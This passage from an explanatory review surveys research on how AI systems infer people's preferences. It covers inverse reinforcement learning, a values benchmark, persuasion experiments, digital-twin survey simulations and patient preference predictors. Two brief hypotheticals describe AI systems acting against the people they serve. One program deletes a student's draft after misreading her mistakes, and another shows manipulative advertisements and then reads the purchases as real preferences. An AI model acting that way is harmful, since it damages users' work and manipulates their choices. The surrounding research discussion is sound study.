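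The characters were invented, so Evans and colleagues could only compare their program with human judgement, and they name finding a better standard as a priority. The program also worked because its designers had specified which mistakes to look for. If the designers choose the wrong mistake, the program can get a person's preferences badly wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that attributes every mistake to temptation might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

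Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the mistakes from data instead. They simulated walkers who were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted, and trained a neural network to imitate how the walkers planned. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a walker plans in the same way on similar tasks. This assumption alone doesn't rule out a walker with reversed preferences, so they also either assumed that the walkers were nearly rational or gave the program the walkers' preferences on some of the tasks.

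Learning the mistakes was sometimes better than assuming the wrong ones. But compared with an exact planner built on a slightly wrong assumption, the neural network lost far more accuracy by planning imprecisely than it gained by learning the mistakes. Better networks could reduce this loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for the assumptions.

It is hard to say how accurate a behavioural model has to be. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a model of perfectly rational behaviour tolerates no errors, while the noisy model tolerates many kinds. These are mathematical results about what can go wrong, but in a 2021 experiment by Chan and colleagues,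 which Skalse and Abate review, more accurate behavioural models reduced the errors in the inferred reward, so partial improvements can still be worthwhile.

Mistakes can even help reveal preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares simulated walkers on a map where a large reward lies beyond a hole and a small one is closer. A rational walker always goes round the hole to the large reward, so his route doesn't reveal whether he values the small one. A short-sighted walker goes for the small reward if it is worth anything to him. A program that accounts for his short-sightedness can therefore infer more about his preferences.

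In some narrow tasks, a program can also recover someone's exact preferences even though the person decides imperfectly. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses repeated yes-or-no decisions in which the only preference to learn is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor might weigh treating healthy patients against missing ill ones. Learning a person's preferences in general means learning far more than one trade-off.

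### How people manage it

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to people as much as to machines, yet people often agree about what someone wants and when she has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Someone watching Miriam at the clinic never seriously considers that she wants the flu and is bad at getting it.

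Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, explain that people can infer a lot from a few observations because they have so much background knowledge. Engineers more often give a program many examples of expert behaviour and little background knowledge. The review describes a neural network that learned to predict the goals of artificial agents, and to some extent their false beliefs, without any built-in theory of mind. Other research found that standard networks had trouble representing false beliefs, and Ho and Griffiths thought a machine would probably need some built-in structure. Language models may have picked up many of the assumptions people share from human writing.

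People don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Still, two people from different countries have far more in common than either would have with an alien.

Armstrong tells a story about such an alien, who notices that humans say different things in public and in private, and when emotional and when calm. Her own species is most sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too. She finds plenty of support for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, and because people also obey the powerful, she decides that the praise is sincere. When a human takes her aside and calmly corrects her, she discounts the correction because it is calm and private. When humans instead try an emotional public announcement,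 it sounds forced, so she discounts that too.

Some readers objected that the alien should be less certain of her theory. Armstrong replied that she might predict human behaviour so well that no failed prediction would make her doubt it. Others suggested that she pick a subject people have reason to lie about and check whether their public or private statements match the facts. This is a good test of honesty about facts, but to know when people have reason to lie, she would already need to know something about what they want. Still others suggested that she ignore what people say and watch how they trade or use energy. But she might then decide that humans don't want to be rich, because they miss so many opportunities to make money that are obvious to her.

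One reader doubted that calm, private statements are more sincere, since some people use strong emotion to say what they would otherwise hold back. If humans disagree about this, the alien's mistake is partly a matter of degree. The most practical objection was that designers can give a machine examples that people have labelled as good or bad. Armstrong agrees that the machine needs labels, but he doesn't know whether it would need a few or many, and the story gives no way to tell.

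### How much, but not why

De Font-Reaulx has another objection to inverse reinforcement learning, which would apply even if a program never mistook an error for a preference. Researchers usually treat the reward function as a utility function, which represents how much a person wants something but not why. It can show that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values being vaccinated as a way to avoid flu. A program that observes her at the clinic may infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself.

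The mistake would show up in new situations. Suppose one program assumes that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, and another assumes that she dislikes having the flu and believes the vaccine helps. Either assumption explains her visit to the clinic. If she learns that she is already immune, the first program still predicts that she will want the vaccine, while the second predicts that she will lose interest. If someone invents a nasal spray that prevents flu, only the second program has a basis for predicting that she will want it.

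However, inverse reinforcement learning can avoid this mistake. The program has a model of what each action leads to, so it can explain an action by a reward that comes later. The walker in Evans and colleagues' experiment gets no reward from most of the streets she walks along, and the program doesn't infer that she likes them. Shah and colleagues separate the model of the world from the reward function, so a program can keep the same reward function and work out what it implies in a different world. Ho and Griffiths explain that, for the same reason, a theory that people act rationally on their utilities can be used to predict behaviour in any new environment.

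De Font-Reaulx accepts part of this. He says that the world models in model-based reinforcement learning, which predict the consequences of actions, provide the basic tools for representing why someone wants something. His objection is therefore strongest against a plain ranking of outcomes, or a program that attaches reward to whatever the person was seen to choose.

Even with a world model, a program faces three difficulties. First, the model has to include the flu, because a program that models only clinics and vaccines can't discover that Miriam cares about illness. Second, the program has to observe her in the right circumstances. If the vaccine always prevents flu and nothing else does, none of her choices will show whether she values the vaccine or avoiding flu for itself. Third, the program has to know what Miriam thinks the vaccine does, which may differ from what it really does.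 Evans and colleagues represent the walker's beliefs separately from the facts, but only about a handful of shops. De Font-Reaulx's formula for instrumental preferences requires Miriam's beliefs about everything that a novel outcome might affect.

### Predicting from other people's choices

Recommender systems such as Spotify's can avoid most of these difficulties because they don't need to explain anything. If people who play the same bands as Ben also tend to play a band he has never heard, the system can suggest it to him. It can do this without information about what he likes in the music, or whether he likes it or just doesn't bother to turn it off.

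With enough data, a model trained only on people's choices can predict them better than psychological theories can. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between gambles, in which competitors had only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and psychologists' and economists' models generally did better than standard machine learning. When researchers later collected choices for more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network with no psychological theory built in predicted them better than every existing theory. A model that combined several classic theories did equally well with much less data.

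A system can predict what people do without knowing what they want. Evans and colleagues mention a man who smokes every day and wishes he could stop. A system could predict every cigarette he smokes and still make the mistake of recommending a place to buy more. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

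A recommender system lacks the data it needs to predict how people would react to an outcome without precedent. It can handle a new song because other listeners soon play it, or because the song resembles older ones. But nobody has taken a drug that removes the need for sleep, so there are no reactions to compare with people's other tastes. A company could ask thousands of people to imagine taking the drug and look for patterns in their answers, but those answers would only be predictions.

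## How well do language models predict a person's preferences in new cases?

Nobody has taken a drug that removes the need for sleep, but people have written a great deal about insomnia, night shifts and their distrust of new medicines. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of such writing. A model can therefore give a plausible answer about whether almost any person would want the drug, while a recommender system would have no data to use.

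A plausible answer may be wrong for a particular person. A model can predict someone's preference correctly only because most people share it, which is often also true of correct predictions by relatives and spouses. A model given someone's past choices can infer the wrong preferences from them.

### The value behind a choice

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if she has to wait longer for an appointment. These doctors all happened to be family doctors. An assistant choosing her next doctor could look for someone who takes time to explain the options or for another family doctor, but another family doctor won't help if she now needs a specialist.

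The researchers used this kind of coincidence to build a test. In one case, an invented user repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants for legal work. The user always chooses the one that is careful to avoid harm and sends regular updates over the one that corrects past mistakes and sends updates only when necessary. The researchers then swap the update habits, so that the assistant that avoids harm rarely sends updates and the one that corrects mistakes sends them often. A language model must predict which one the user would choose now. Picking the assistant that avoids harm means the model has followed the user's value, while picking the one that sends frequent updates means it has followed what the researchers call a shallow preference, or surface feature.

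The full test uses eleven values, such as honesty, justice and respect for tradition, and twenty pairs of surface features. Each model answered about 12,000 questions, and before each one it saw 5, 20 or 40 of the user's earlier choices. The table gives the share of answers that followed the value. For the last two columns, the researchers changed the instructions and used a smaller sample of questions.

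| Model | Plain question | Told to go by the user's underlying values | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |
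| All nine | 30% | 33% | 25% |

Every model scored below the 50% expected by chance, so all of them favoured the surface feature. Larger models did slightly worse overall, and the smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons within a family. The result also depended on the value. Models followed respect for tradition 51% of the time, concern for everyone's welfare 42% of the time, and honesty and self-improvement less often.

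Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score, apparently because the models' explanations often mentioned the surface features. The newest model in the test dates from April 2025, so these figures don't cover models released in 2026.

### Is following the surface feature a mistake?

The user's earlier choices fit both explanations equally well. Suppose that the value adds *v* points to an option's utility for the user, and the surface feature adds *s*. In every earlier choice, one option had both, so it was ahead by *v* + *s*. In the test question, the option with the value is ahead by only *v* − *s*. By the logit rule from the experiments with sweets, the user chooses it with probability

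P(option with the value) = 1 / [1 + exp(*s* − *v*)]

A user with *v* = 3 and *s* = 1 chooses an option that has both features about 98% of the time, and so does a user with *v* = 1 and *s* = 3. But when one option has the value and the other option has the other feature, the user who cares more about the value chooses it 88% of the time, and the other user only 12% of the time. Forty earlier choices in which one option had both features are no better than five for telling these users apart, so even a perfect reasoner's score would not necessarily have changed with more examples. The models' scores hardly changed, from 31% with the fewest examples to 30% with forty.

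An observer can settle the question only by already knowing what people care about when they choose such things. Someone choosing legal software may well care more about how often it interrupts than about whether it prevents new mistakes or corrects old ones, since both are good. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable. In one of their examples, according to the description, keeping the user informed may help prevent problems. A user who wanted to avoid harm would then have an instrumental reason to want updates, so the surface feature is not entirely separate from the value.

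The models' performance under explicit instructions is harder to excuse. When the researchers told them to go by the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences, the score rose only to 33%. The instruction didn't say which preferences were shallow and which reflected values, so a model could have mistaken the wish to be kept informed for a value. But online participants who had read definitions of both could usually tell them apart, with 91% accuracy for the features the researchers kept.

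Ashkinaze and colleagues also gave people and models an easier task, in which they stated which value a user preferred and asked which of two assistants that user would choose. Twenty people gave the answer that fitted the value in 91% of 200 trials, and the models did so in 95%. In another check, people matched the descriptions to the right pair of labels 98% of the time, and the models 99%. The models could therefore apply a value when told what it was, but they had trouble inferring it from the user's choices.

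Neither check gave people the models' main task, so there is no human score to compare with 30%. People who saw only the user's earlier choices might also have followed the surface feature. The benchmark is better evidence of how these models behave by default than of any human advantage over them. That behavior still matters for de Font-Reaulx's proposal, because a machine must identify someone's reasons before it can derive new preferences from them.

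*DVMap* (2026) reports that larger models were better at predicting people's answers to new questions about values from demographic details such as age or education, although the gains shrank above four billion parameters, a modest size. Knowing what groups of people tend to value helps with that task. Size didn't help in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, which requires a model to work out what one person values from that person's choices.

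### Finding out what someone wants

An observer who can talk to the target doesn't have to rely on past choices. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could discover and use someone's preferences in conversation. The model had to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affected three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The target might want more of one and less of another.

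In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that chose whichever proposal best served its assigned preferences, given the facts it had. It lacked four of the nine facts. If it learned two particular ones, it would switch to the persuader's proposal, but if it learned all four, it would switch to a different proposal. The persuader had to work out what the target would prefer after learning some facts and not others. This is the calculation in de Font-Reaulx's formula, with the target's wants held fixed while its beliefs change.

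When the researchers displayed the target's preferences and knowledge, o3 excelled. When they hid this information, o3 did no better than chance, even though the target would answer any question truthfully. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. The researchers think o3 struggled to plan the several steps needed to get the information and use it. If so, the experiment tested o3's ability to ask the right questions more than its ability to predict from the answers.

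In later experiments with human targets, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, most clearly when it could see the relevant information about the target. Moore and colleagues suggest that people can be persuaded through rhetoric by someone who doesn't understand their minds well. A model's ability to persuade someone is therefore weak evidence that it can predict what that person wants.

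### Standing in for a known person

In the experiments so far, the researchers made up the preferences, so they couldn't test whether a model is right about a real person. Research on digital twins can test this. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a digital twin uses one person's real responses and has to answer new questions as that person would.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early example. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The researchers then gave each transcript to the language model GPT-4o and told it to answer as that person. The participants separately answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, behaviour and background, then answered them again two weeks later.

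The model gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which the researchers call normalized accuracy. This adjusts for people's inconsistency, though a model could in principle match people's answers more often than they match their own.

But the correction can make a score look better than it is. In a 2026 revision of the study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and compared it with a rule that always gives the most common answer. The last two columns below follow from their accuracy figures:

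| Way of predicting a survey answer | Correct | Share of people's agreement with themselves | Share of the gap closed between the most common answer and self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
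| The person's own answer two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A rule that ignores the person already scores 75% on the corrected measure, and demographic details add almost nothing. But the interviews and surveys gave the model information about individuals, since it closed half of the remaining gap with the interview alone and two-thirds with both.

Park and colleagues also compared these simulations with one that had no information about the person. When given only demographic details, Opus 5.5 agreed with the uninformed simulation more often than with the person (75% versus 61%). When given the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person more often (73% versus 64%).

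Much of this success may not require predicting preferences about anything new. Participants had probably thought about many of the issues before, and some survey questions are about facts. The interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. The researchers' example of such an inference concerns a fact rather than a preference. A participant mentions being enrolled in school, so the model can reasonably infer that the person probably has no supervisor at work.

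The participants also played five games in which they could share or keep real money. Adding the interview and survey answers didn't improve predictions here. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5 had an average error of 0.29 with those answers and 0.27 with only demographic details. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The model's predictions were too close to the choices that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value without showing how they act when money or their reputation is at stake.

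They also trained another model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' own responses. The trained model reduced the error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so a model can have a low average error even if it can't tell people apart.

### When the average person is a better guide

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested for this kind of failure in four public datasets. They compared each model with a rule that predicts the average of other people's answers to the same question. They then subtracted that average from both the real answers and the predictions, as in the example of Dora and the opera, to see whether the model predicted how one person differs from the rest.

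| Source of the answers | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation between people that the model accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500, a survey of 2,058 people | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 18 later studies of people from the same group | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| A 2016 US election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | Qwen2.5-14B, trained on other studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

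Accuracy is out of 100. The researchers calculated it somewhat differently for each source, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The average answer was more accurate in every row. The last column shows the squared correlation between the predicted and real differences from the average, where 100% would be a perfect correlation.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins predicted answers in the survey of 2,058 people with 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the rate at which people reproduced their own answers. In Ahn and colleagues' slightly different reconstruction, the model reached 89% of that rate, but predicting the average answer for everyone reached 93%.

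The models learned something about individuals, but only a little of what could be learned. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned GPT-4.1's predictions to other participants in the same study, the 4.4% fell almost to zero. In the survey of 2,058 people, participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. From these repeated answers, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation around the average is stable and the other 39% is noise that no observer could predict. GPT-4.1 mini accounted for only about 9% of the stable part.

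Most of the stable variation is specific to particular questions. For example, one person might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, without giving higher or lower ratings in general. The model recovered about a tenth of this variation. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%, but an observer doesn't have an earlier answer when the outcome is new.

As in the study of couples, the comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the average is calculated from other participants' answers, which the models had not seen. No such average exists for a question that nobody has answered, so a model could be useful for estimating what most people would say, even if it can't tell individuals apart. Across 133 questions in the later studies, GPT-4.1's average prediction correlated at 0.77 with the average human answer.

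### Why do the results differ?

Park and colleagues' simulations predicted survey answers clearly better than always guessing the most common answer, whereas the models that Ahn and colleagues tested did worse than always guessing the average. Different scoring rules probably explain part of this difference. Park and colleagues gave credit only for choosing the same answer, while Ahn and colleagues mostly gave partial credit for being close, which favours always guessing near the middle. But the scoring can't explain why the models in Ahn and colleagues' study accounted for so little of the variation between people.

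Accuracy also depends on the questions. People's opinions on politics, religion and social issues tend to go together, so an interview that reveals some of them helps predict the others. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in the survey of 2,058 people. On ten questions about support for policies, GPT-4.1 mini recovered variation in how individuals answered particular questions that made up 13.4% of all variation around the average. On 29 other questions, the figure was only 0.4%, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable. On the money games, where a person's opinions are less informative, Park and colleagues' simulations were no better than the average.

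Newer models don't seem to be the main reason for the difference. Given the same detailed records about each person, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro accounted for 2.2% to 3.4% of the variation in the later studies, less than GPT-4.1 did. Given the interviews, Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 69.4% of survey answers, hardly more than the 68.85% that GPT-4o scored in 2024. The two versions of that study aren't strictly comparable, but they give little sign that a better model predicts much more accurately from the same interview.

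Better information helped more, though the gain was small in some settings. In the later studies, GPT-4.1 accounted for 0.1% of the variation with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with the full records. Some of the shortfall comes from how models use the records. A standard statistical method accounted for 9.0% with the same records, and for 15.4% in the survey of 2,058 people, where GPT-4.1 mini accounted for 5.3%. However, the statistical method had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions, which nobody would have for an unprecedented outcome.

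Training a model on human answers can make its predictions more varied without making them more accurate for individuals. When researchers trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, its predictions for the later studies varied almost as much as people's real answers, but it became worse at predicting who would give which answer. A company that checked only whether its simulated customers disagreed as much as real ones might wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

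Some kinds of personal information help models predict a person's answers less than others. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as each person. Neither including the posts nor adding more of them consistently improved the predictions. For people with unusually high or low scores, the models often predicted scores near the middle of the scale, or did well at one end and badly at the other.

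When Di Cursi and colleagues instead gave the models a person's actual personality scores, GPT-4 in particular could turn them into consistent answers. This is easy, since someone with a high score for extraversion will probably agree that they are outgoing. But it fits the pattern in the benchmark of values and in o3's conversations, where models did much better when researchers told them what a person was like or wanted than when they had to find out for themselves. The tasks differ a lot, and all of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

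Predictions by digital twins and by spouses have had similar correlations with people's answers in separate studies, but the questions and calculations were different. Ahn and colleagues report that in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the original report of the later studies, the average correlation for the twins was about 0.2. In the 1986 study by Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale, husbands' and wives' predictions about new product concepts correlated at 0.27 with their partner's preferences. A fair test of whether a friend or spouse does better than a digital twin would have both predict the same person's answers.

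### Predicting how people will rank a statement

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used predictions of individual preferences to help groups find common ground. In 2024 they presented their system, the Habermas Machine, in *Science*. It used versions of the company's Chinchilla language model. Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a political question, and the system drafted several statements that the group might agree on. A separate model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, based on the opinion that member had written. The system then chose a draft by combining the predicted rankings, much as an election with ranked ballots does.

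This is a modest form of generative theory of mind, because nobody in the group had seen the drafts before. In the best-known result, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But that figure depends on how well the system wrote as well as how well it predicted. A clear, moderate statement might appeal to almost everyone in the group, so the system could succeed without predicting how members' preferences differ.

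### Predicting what patients would want

Treatment decisions for patients who can't speak for themselves are a more serious test. Most people leave no written instructions, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that the instructions people do leave often fail to cover the situation that arises. Relatives then have to predict the patient's wishes, and are often wrong.

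In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using a statistical model they called a Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. The model would then estimate what a patient who can't communicate would most likely want, based on the preferences of similar people. People's treatment preferences correlate with characteristics such as age, religion and education.

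*Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of related research, says such models may do better than estranged relatives or court-appointed surrogates, whose predictions are often no better than chance. That is a low standard, and a model based on population data would also treat two patients with the same characteristics identically, even if one feared pain above all and the other wanted to live as long as possible.

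Critics object that such a prediction fails to respect a patient's autonomy because it doesn't rest on the patient's own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, respond by proposing a language model that learns from data about the individual. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of the proposal, gives social media posts as an example of such data.

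The proposed predictor is not yet a working system. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the proposers' later reply to their critics, calls it "envisioned" and discusses what it would be like "if realized". The predictor's accuracy therefore cannot yet be compared with the 68% that relatives achieved in the review by Shalowitz and colleagues.

Research on digital twins gives mixed hints about how well a language model would predict a patient's treatment wishes. The results with Facebook posts are discouraging for a predictor that relies on social media, though those models were old and predicted personality rather than treatment wishes. An interview about the patient's life and values looks more promising, since interviews helped Opus 5.5 predict people's attitudes.

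Earp and colleagues' proposal also faces the problem that Ahn and colleagues identified. A model could learn from a patient's personal data and still mostly give the average person's answer. It would then be open to the same objection as the population model, even though its answers would appear to be the patient's own. A good test would use questions on which patients disagree, such as whether to join a clinical trial, and compare the model with the most common answer among similar patients. Testing it on a treatment that nearly everyone wants, like the stroke drug, would not reveal the problem, because the average answer would usually be right.

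*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a related experiment on whether GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 adjust their medical recommendations when a patient says, for instance, that quality of life matters more than length of life. A model that ignored such a statement would be a poor substitute for a relative. But using a stated value is easier than inferring one, and many patients never state theirs.

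### How new were the cases?

The table sorts this research by the four grades of novelty, from 1 (a new item of a familiar kind) to 4 (an outcome without precedent for anyone). It also shows whether a model could have produced the result from knowledge of people in general.

| Research | What the model predicted | Grade | Could knowledge of people in general explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
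| Ashkinaze and colleagues | An invented user's choice when familiar features change places | 2 | It could explain why models favoured the surface feature |
| Moore and colleagues, first experiment | What a program would prefer after learning new facts | 2 | No, because the program's preferences varied at random |
| Park and colleagues, survey | People's attitudes, behaviour and background | Mostly not novel | Only partly, since interviews added about ten percentage points |
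| Park and colleagues, games | How people would share money | 1 | Yes, since the average choice was as good a guide |
| Ahn and colleagues | Answers in surveys and experiments | Mostly not novel or 1 | Almost entirely |
| Di Cursi and colleagues | Answers to a personality test | Not a preference | Largely |
| Tessler and colleagues | How people would rank draft statements | 1 | Possibly, if some drafts appealed to everyone |
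| Patient preference predictors | Treatment wishes | Mostly 3 | No test yet of the personalized version |

The survey simulation based on interviews was the clearest success with real people, but its questions were the least novel. It also relied on topics where one opinion predicts another well. Someone's views on abortion and gun control may be very useful for predicting how they vote, but they are of little use for predicting whether that person would want to stay awake for the rest of their life.

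An interview could still help with the sleep drug if it covered relevant subjects. A participant might mention that she dreads hospitals and that she never has time to see her children. A model would then have to connect these remarks to the drug and estimate which would matter more to her. Park and colleagues' results show that a model can sometimes use a remark on one subject to answer a question about another. They don't show whether it can weigh two remarks that favor opposite answers when nobody else's answer is available as a guide.

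## What would make a machine's predictions reliable?

To predict whether a particular woman would take the sleep drug, a machine would have to infer what she wants and what she believes about the drug. It would have to base its prediction on the reasons for her past choices rather than their surface features, and detect when it had too little information. It would also have to account for the possibility that the drug would change what words such as "night" and "rest" mean. Researchers have proposed methods for each of these tasks, but have mostly tested them on simple or simulated cases.

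### Modelling what someone wants and believes

A Bayesian model of theory of mind represents a person's wants and beliefs separately, but a researcher usually has to list in advance every want and belief it can consider. A language model can suggest plausible ones for almost any situation, though it often weighs them badly. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, combine the two:

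1. The language model proposes hypotheses about what a person prefers.
2. For each hypothesis, it estimates how likely someone with those preferences would be to take each available action, given what that person can see.
3. The person acts, and an ordinary program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every hypothesis.

In their first test, a character can eat at a Chinese, a Mexican or a Japanese restaurant. He walks away from an open Chinese restaurant until he can see that the Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that he likes Japanese food most and Chinese food next. GPT-4o wrote twenty hypotheses, including this one, and each started with a probability of 5%. The combined method raised the right one to 48.4%, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant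 was open and the character still turned back, the combined method correctly lowered the hypothesis to 0.3%.

The method can also identify choices that reveal little about a person's preferences. In another test, a character named Alice ate four meals, but illness or a lack of options kept her from eating what she liked at three of them. The combined method assigned 37.1% probability to two of her true preferences, for Thai and Indian food. The language model alone assigned them 4.7% and mostly inferred that she liked plain or comforting food.

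On a harder benchmark, with 300 scenarios about people looking for things in an apartment, the method inferred the right goal 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for human participants. But when the person in the scenario had a false belief, it was right only 46.6% of the time, compared with 76.7% for humans. This is a serious weakness for predicting new preferences, because de Font-Reaulx's formula uses the target's beliefs, whether or not they are true.

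In *HyperTrace*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on real people's choices. Their system keeps five written hypotheses about what a chatbot user wants, such as brief practical answers or more cautious wording. When the user picks one of several replies, a language model scores each reply under each hypothesis, and the logit rule turns the scores into probabilities. Hypotheses that predicted the choice well gain weight. For 50 users with long histories, the resulting profiles predicted 61.4% of later choices, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. The system ignored about half of the users' turns because they carried no useful evidence, and its accuracy fell to 50.5% when the researchers made it use every turn. The later choices were new but of a familiar kind, so the result is only weak evidence about how well the method would predict preferences about stranger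 outcomes.

The Bayesian calculation can only weigh the hypotheses it receives. If the language model never suggests that Miriam is afraid of needles, no amount of evidence will lead the program to that explanation. *AutoToM*, a similar system, sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, overlooks mental states that matter, or misjudges how likely an action is when several hypotheses are alike. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotypes.

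An explicit model lets an observer ask what would happen if the target believed something else. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated pedestrians who walk to 24 places. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences and which places the pedestrian thinks are open, then predicts the destination from these estimates and the route so far. The researchers could edit either estimate and rerun the prediction. Changing the preferences moved the predicted destinations towards places that suited them, and marking a place as closed made it a less likely destination, though the effect was complicated. The network was about as accurate as a similar one without editable beliefs, so the main gain was the ability to ask such questions. But it was trained on the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences,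 which nobody can supply for real people.

A language model might not need this separate machinery. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer theory-of-mind questions lost 2.4% accuracy in five unfamiliar settings, while a model trained to copy correct answers lost 7.1%. But those questions had known answers and weren't about people's reactions to new outcomes.

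Other results also support keeping the calculation explicit. In *BayesBench* (2026), language models could often infer which of four types of viewer someone was from their film ratings, but didn't reliably use this to predict the person's rating of another film. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that a model can make the choices a Bayesian reasoner would make without doing the same reasoning. Such a model could predict well in familiar cases but become unreliable when the case changes.

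### Generalizing from the reason for a choice

In the Deep Value Benchmark, language models usually followed the surface feature of a user's past choices instead of the value behind them. Robots can make a similar mistake. Someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush and a sketchbook for an art class, and the robot must then choose between a toothbrush, a dish scrubber and modelling clay. It might pick the toothbrush because the word resembles "paintbrush", or the scrubber because it looks a bit like a paintbrush, but only the clay is useful for the class.

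In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) try to make a robot generalize from a person's purpose. A language model compares movements the person prefers with those they don't, and writes down an intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the language model decides whether it serves that intent. If it does, the robot treats it as the equivalent object from training. Given the intent to pack art supplies, the robot treats clay as a paintbrush and a toothbrush as a distraction. It can then reuse its learned reward function without further training.

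The researchers tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects the robot hadn't seen in training. They measured how often it could tell which of two movements the person would prefer. It did 20% better than the next best method on the two harder tasks, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer, and 7% better on the two simpler ones. The other methods included matching objects by appearance or description, and asking the language model to match them without first inferring an intent. A real robot arm also favoured clay when packing art supplies, and an iPhone over a paper ring when storing valuables.

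In the simulations, a reward function written by the researchers stood in for the person, and each intent could be stated in a few words. Real reasons are often less clear. If someone packs a metal paintbrush and a screwdriver, the intent could be to pack metal things or things for an art project. The language model may also describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly, and Amin and colleagues say the level of detail can vary unpredictably. Clay, for example, belongs with "art supplies" but not with "painting supplies".

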